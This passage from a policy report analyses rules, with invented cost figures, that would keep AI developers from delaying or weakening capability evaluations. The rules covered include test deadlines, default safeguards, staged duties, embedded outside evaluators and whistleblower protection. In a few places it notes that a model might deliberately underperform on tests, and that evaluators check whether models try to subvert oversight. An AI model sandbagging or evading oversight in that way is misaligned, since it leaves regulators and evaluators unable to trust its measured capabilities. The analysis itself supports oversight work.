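These studies apply best to rules based on training compute, since a company can choose how much compute to use just as it can choose how many people to employ. They apply less well to capability thresholds, because a developer doesn't know in advance exactly what a training run will teach a model and so can't aim to stay just below the threshold as a French employer can. The developer has more control over the measured score, through weak elicitation or the timing of the test. The difference between tax forms and payroll records is the closer parallel, because a low score from a weak test doesn't make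 the model less dangerous, whereas a firm that keeps its payroll at 49 really is smaller than one with 50.

Researchers also couldn't repeat the French method on AI developers. They would need a measure that is comparable across firms, and enough firms to distinguish a real cluster from chance. There are few leading developers, most release only a few major models a year, and they use different tests and thresholds. If four models in one year scored just below their developers' thresholds, the cause might be avoidance, honest caution in setting the thresholds, or luck. To tell which, an investigator would need an individual company's internal records, much as the EPA needed the studies in chemical companies' files.

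## Rules that make postponement less attractive

Outsiders can rarely prove why a test or decision was late, so regulators may do better to make lateness unprofitable whatever its cause. The worked example of postponement allows a rough comparison of rules that might do this. In that example, a test has a 30% chance of finding that a model has crossed a threshold, and that finding would trigger a duty costing $50 million a month. If the model has crossed, each month without safeguards costs the developer $5 million in expected harm and $2 million in expected penalties. Waiting a month therefore gains the developer $12.9 million on average.

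| Rule | Gain from a month's delay |
|---|---|
| Duty starts with a finding (base case) | $12.9 million |
| Fixed test date, with a $15 million charge for each month late | −$2.1 million |
| Safeguards on until a test rules the threshold out | −$35 million |
| Early warning that leads only to $2 million a month of closer testing | $0 |
| Duty split into five equal steps | $2.1 million a step |
| Compulsory report, with no duty after a bad finding | −$0.6 million |
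| Backdated duty, if the regulator always recovers the full cost | −$2.1 million |
| Outside evaluator who notices every delay | $7.5 million |
| Staff protection that makes discovery a one-in-two chance | $10.5 million |

These figures are invented, like the original ones, and they measure only the gain from waiting. Under several of the rules, a developer could still avoid the duty in other ways.

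### Test dates that cost something to miss

A fixed test date, like those in Anthropic's first policy, takes away the developer's choice of when to test. In the example, a date matters only if missing it costs the developer more than $12.9 million a month, whether or not its model turns out to be dangerous. A penalty of that size still wouldn't deter a developer that was certain its model had crossed the threshold, since it would gain $43 million by waiting.

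A regulator could impose a freeze instead of guessing the right fine. The developer couldn't start a larger training run or give the model to more staff until it finished the test. A freeze is hardest on the companies in the greatest hurry. The rule also needs a deadline for deciding whether the model meets the threshold, or the developer could test on time and then delay that decision.

The usual objection is that deadlines produce rushed, weak tests. Anthropic made this argument when it doubled its testing interval in 2024, and the example suggests that it has force. Suppose a hurried test catches only a third of real crossings. The developer then escapes the duty in 20% of cases, which is worth

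0.2 × (50 − 5) = 9

million dollars a month, and nobody can call it late. A deadline on its own may therefore replace late tests with poor ones.

Separate rules for when testing starts and how long it lasts would discourage delay. A developer would have to begin by a set date and allow a minimum period, such as the EU Code of Practice's example of 20 business days. It could have more time if it published its reasons and accepted the freeze in the meantime. Full testing takes money and staff time even when a model is plainly harmless, so an inexpensive screening test should come first. Developers could still dispute when the time limit began.

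### Safeguards on until a test clears the model

Under this rule the developer pays for safeguards from the first day, and only a test that rules out the threshold can release it from them. In the example a test has a 70% chance of clearing the model, so a month's delay costs

(1 − 0.3) × 50 = 35

million dollars. A developer that expects to pass will want to test early. One that expects to fail has little reason to hurry, but the safeguards are already running, so its delay does much less damage. Leaving the question open gains it nothing either. Anthropic's policy worked roughly this way when the company released Claude Opus 4.

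But the developer still gains from weak elicitation. A test that misses two-thirds of crossings is worth the same $9 million a month as under a fixed date, because the company again avoids a duty it should have met. A developer can also make the default cheaper by narrowing what the safeguards must achieve, as critics accused Anthropic of doing shortly before that release.

The rule also burdens harmless models, which make up 70% of models in the example. That burden is tolerable when the safeguard is a filter on a few biology topics. It would be far harder to accept if the required safeguard were a halt, because every new model would begin with a pause. The pause might never end if no available test could show that a model was below the threshold, which was close to Anthropic's position on automated research in 2026.

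### Declaring what a test assumes

If a test that finds no dangerous capability frees a developer from its obligations, someone has to check that the test was reliable. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to list and justify each assumption behind their evaluations, subject to review by outside experts.

For a model that already exists, they name three main assumptions. The developer must have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm. Its test tasks must be good stand-ins for the dangerous tasks, so that a model that fails the tests would also fail at the dangerous tasks. And its testers must have brought out enough of the model's ability. A forecast about future models needs further assumptions, including that a recognisable early ability always appears before the dangerous one and that the developer is tracking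 everything that makes its models better.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers could partly justify a claim that elicitation was adequate when the danger is human misuse. Testers have an advantage over any attacker because they can use a model that hasn't learned to refuse, and can train it further, while the public gets only a monitored service. For a model that might cause harm on its own, they see no current way to show that elicitation was adequate. The model might deliberately underperform, or it might respond to a technique that nobody has discovered.

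One proposal would let regulators halt development of high-risk systems if a developer didn't adequately justify its assumptions. This would make a weak test as costly as a bad result and remove the $9 million gain. But according to the proposal, developers can't yet justify many of these assumptions, so a strict regulator might have to stop frontier development now. People who think the danger is severe may accept that, but a legislature that doesn't is unlikely to pass the rule. A developer subject to the rule would fight hard over whether its systems were high-risk.

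A milder, more practical version would require the developer to file its assumptions, its elicitation plan and the score that would count as crossing the threshold before testing. It could then no longer decide, after seeing a high score, that the test had been too easy. Reviewers could also ask it to run the same prompting and tools on a public benchmark and compare its results with other people's. A company might file pages of standard text, and some assumptions would have to stay private because they could alert attackers to new methods.

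### How wide an early-warning buffer must be

Because an early warning leads only to closer testing, a developer has little to gain by avoiding one. Whether it comes early enough depends on how fast models improve. If a capability measure doubles every four months, then between tests six months apart it grows by a factor of

2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8

If the warning line is set at half the capability threshold, a model just under the line at one test could be 1.4 times over the threshold at the next without having triggered a warning.

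The buffer must also cover the time it takes to respond to a warning. If closer testing takes one month, the determination another and the safeguards four, the measured capability keeps growing for six months after the test that gives the warning.

| Months between tests | Growth between tests | Growth by the time safeguards are ready |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7x | 4.8x |
| 6 | 2.8x | 8x |
| 12 | 8x | 23x |

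A company that tests every six months would therefore need to set its warning at one-eighth of the threshold. If the doubling time fell to two months, it would need to set it at one sixty-fourth. A company whose models speed up its own research would have to test more often, set the warning lower, or prepare the safeguards before any warning.

Barnett and Thiergart doubt that developers can rely on such a margin. Nobody can predict how large the gap between a warning ability and a dangerous one will be, and the two might appear together if both depend on some other improvement. The arithmetic also works only with a measure that can keep growing, such as the length of task a model can complete, because one-eighth of a 90% score on a fixed test means very little.

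A low alert threshold triggers alerts long before there is any danger, and staff may learn to discount them. The developer also chooses where to set the threshold and may be free to move it after an alert, as Google DeepMind is.

### Dividing a duty into steps

A single, very costly duty gives a developer a strong reason to delay evaluation. A regulator could divide a duty costing $50 million a month into five steps of $10 million, each tied to a slightly higher capability. The total burden would stay the same, but each step would be easier to enforce. If the regulator has a one-in-ten chance of discovering a delay, it needs a penalty of $450 million a month to deter delay when the full duty is at stake, but only $90 million a month for a single step, assuming that the expected harm also divides equally.

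Karnofsky's account of Anthropic supports this approach. He describes how the ASL-3 requirements spurred staff to prepare, while the ASL-4 requirements mostly created pressure to avoid concluding that a model had reached that level. OpenAI's limited release of Astra is an example of a partial measure.

More steps mean more thresholds to define, test and argue about. Some duties are also hard to divide into steps. Filters can cover more topics and exclude more users as a model improves, but a company that has built four-fifths of the protection it needs against a foreign intelligence service may still have its model weights stolen. A regulator could at least spread out the preparation by requiring some spending and construction at the lower steps, but the last step would still be the expensive one, and a developer might stop just below it.

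### Reports without an automatic penalty

A rule can remove the obligations a threshold triggers, rather than divide them, and require only that the developer report what it finds. Anthropic moved towards this in February 2026. Its Risk Reports cover the overall risk, how much of it the company adds, and why the company is going ahead. If the decision to go ahead depends partly on how much the company adds to existing risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Williams and Freund wrote in March that no other frontier developer explained such decisions in a structured way.

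A developer with nothing to lose from a bad finding has little reason to postpone the evaluation, but also little reason to act on the result. In the example, safeguards cost $50 million a month and reduce the developer's own expected losses by $5 million. A developer that considered only its own finances would test on time, report the danger and leave the safeguards off.

Reports change nothing unless directors, customers or governments respond to them. Williams and Freund valued the new transparency but noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR disputed the August report's treatment of automated research. McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, then promised new safety and security measures and a new report on where the company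 stood against its policy. This suggests that outside review can help a little, although Anthropic made the promise voluntarily.

Publishing a report always carries some risk for a company, because investors may sell their shares and legislators may write stricter laws. A company that fears this can publish on time but use vague language. Preparing a long report also takes staff away from testing, though a regulator could reduce this work by asking for the same few figures each time.

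### Counting from when the developer should have known

A backdated duty starts on the day the developer knew, or should have known, that its model had crossed the threshold. The American rule on chemical risks and the EU's rule on training compute already tie the start of a duty to what the company knows. Under this principle, Anthropic's 30-day clock for internal models would start when staff had good evidence of a greater risk, even if executives had not signed a decision.

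A developer can't go back and apply safeguards for a month it missed, so the regulator has to impose a financial penalty instead. If the regulator always recovered the $50 million that the developer saved, waiting would cost the developer $2.1 million. But the regulator would have to prove when the developer should have known that its model had crossed the threshold, and would sometimes fail. In the example, waiting is profitable unless the regulator succeeds at least 86% of the time. If it could recover three times the saving, it would need to succeed only 29% of the time.

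The main danger is that a court, judging in hindsight, could mistake an honest failure to detect an ability for neglect. Testers in 2028 may easily bring out an ability that careful testers missed in 2026. A developer that followed a declared test plan should have a defence in such cases.

The rule could also make staff less candid. An admission of doubt, like the one in Anthropic's private August report, would become evidence against the company, so its lawyers would advise staff not to put such doubts in writing. A "should have known" standard partly addresses this, because deliberate ignorance would be no excuse, but it is harder to prove what a company would have found than to produce a written admission.

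### Bringing in outsiders

An auditor or government institute doesn't lose sales when a model turns out to be dangerous, so it has less reason than the developer to delay that finding. But it needs the power to make the finding itself, because noticing a delay does little when the penalty is small. It also needs prompt access, since a company that takes a month to grant access delays the result by a month. The European Commission can now demand such access, while Illinois's annual audits will catch late tests only afterwards.

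Some evaluators argue that they need to work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such testing couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier. An evaluator on site could also notice that a test planned for March hadn't happened by April.

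In September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would embed independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. By early December, Anthropic had gone considerably further than OpenAI.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted content. METR's earlier, heavily redacted study of Anthropic's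 research speed was separate from the September pledge.

These rights belong to the highest of three tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators look at narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report, so the evaluator assigned to one of Anthropic's main capability thresholds has the weakest right to contradict the company in public. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

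OpenAI named its first four assessors, whose projects differ in scope, on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, the research nonprofit Transluce, stated its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and said its access wasn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether they can see more than the agreement covers. Transluce can publicly list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and OpenAI's board safety committee will receive the unredacted findings.

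| Assessor | What it examines | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert oversight | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment of monitoring is planned | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | OpenAI's tests of model alignment | Six weeks; can't publish results on internal-only models |
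| Goodfire | Models' inner workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of assessors, since nobody had forced OpenAI to do this, but concluded that the terms didn't meet Altman's pledge. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) objected that OpenAI had the final say on much of what the assessors would investigate. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment in early 2027.

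On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, thought OpenAI's limits on access could leave Apollo without a definitive finding. If so, the outside assessment would leave the question open, as many internal ones do.

The timing of capability findings depends as much on what evaluators study in these pilots as on what they can access. OpenAI's assessors are studying whether its models behave as intended and whether its safeguards work. Their published assignments don't include deciding when a model becomes High or Critical. METR has broader rights at Anthropic, but the company's executives still make that decision. An evaluator can, however, embarrass a company that decides late.

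Evaluators also need the goodwill of the companies they examine. METR relies on these companies for access to their models and for free use of them. Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, and the two run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such ties. An evaluator that expects to need access again next year may soften a finding or avoid asking for a sensitive document. A law could have a regulator assign evaluators and pay them from a levy on developers, which would make them less dependent on developers for access and money.

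Even a fully independent evaluator may lack the capacity to reach a finding quickly. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site. They had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, and Mother Jones quotes one of them as saying the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. If a law made outsiders responsible for determinations, it would have to specify what happens if they are late. Keeping safeguards on until they decided would prevent the developer from gaining by slowing them down.

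### Staff who report a shelved test

Employees are often the first to know that a manager has moved a test or left a draft result unsigned. Protecting employees who report this raises the chance of discovery, but it works best alongside a serious penalty. In the example, waiting would lose $1.5 million if the penalty were $100 million and the chance of discovery were one in two.

SB 53 already protects some staff who report to California's attorney general, whose office has shown it will sue a leading developer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November the office sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and what it called other losses of control. The reported allegations concern the incidents, not late findings.

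Embedded evaluators create another route for such reports, but it is less clear who may use it. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence doesn't settle it. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If they are, fewer delays will be reported, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

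OpenAI's agreement with Apollo could have a similar effect. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts the assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. She also objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. That would help an assessor who knows whom to ask for, but an employee who wants to report a shelved test needs to be able to contact the assessors privately first.

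Companies have a legitimate reason to control what employees tell outsiders about evaluations, because a careless disclosure could reveal how to build a better model or get around a safeguard. Reports about timing seldom need such details. A rule could protect any employee who tells a regulator or an appointed evaluator that a test was due on one date and happened on another, or that the company is overdue in deciding whether a result crosses the threshold. The company might respond by telling fewer people the schedule, so the evaluator should receive it in advance.

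### A workable combination

These rules work better together because some of them close loopholes in others. For example, a developer might have to test its models, including those it uses only internally, every six months or after each fourfold increase in effective compute, whichever came first. Before each round, it would file its assumptions, its elicitation plan and the score that counts as crossing the threshold. Testing would last at least 20 business days, and the decision on whether a model had crossed the threshold would be due a month later.

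If a developer missed the evaluation deadline, or the evidence couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, the safeguards for that threshold would apply until a test showed that it hadn't. Stalling would lose the developer $35 million a month. An outside evaluator would hold the schedule and could publish the planned and actual dates without redactions, and staff could tell the evaluator in confidence if the schedule changed.

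The $9 million gain from weak testing would remain, so the evaluator would also need to repeat some of the tests. If it caught weak testing three times in ten, the practice would no longer be profitable once the penalty exceeded $150 million for each month the model had wrongly gone without safeguards. That is far above California's current maximum fine and would probably require new legislation.

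The default would have to be different where the duty is close to a halt. A missed deadline could block the company's next larger training run but let it keep using its current models, and earlier steps could require the company to build security before that security was needed. Neither measure settles what a company should do if it can't protect its weights against states while its competitors carry on. Anthropic's reason for withdrawing its promise to pause would apply again, unless the rule bound those competitors too.

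Any fixed schedule can miss a model crossing the threshold between two tests, and an evaluator can't check a model that nobody has told it about. Purchases of chips and electricity might reveal a large training run, but they reveal much less about improvements that need little extra compute. A model that deliberately underperforms could also score below the threshold on a scheduled test, even if the developer had filed an honest plan and given its testers plenty of time.
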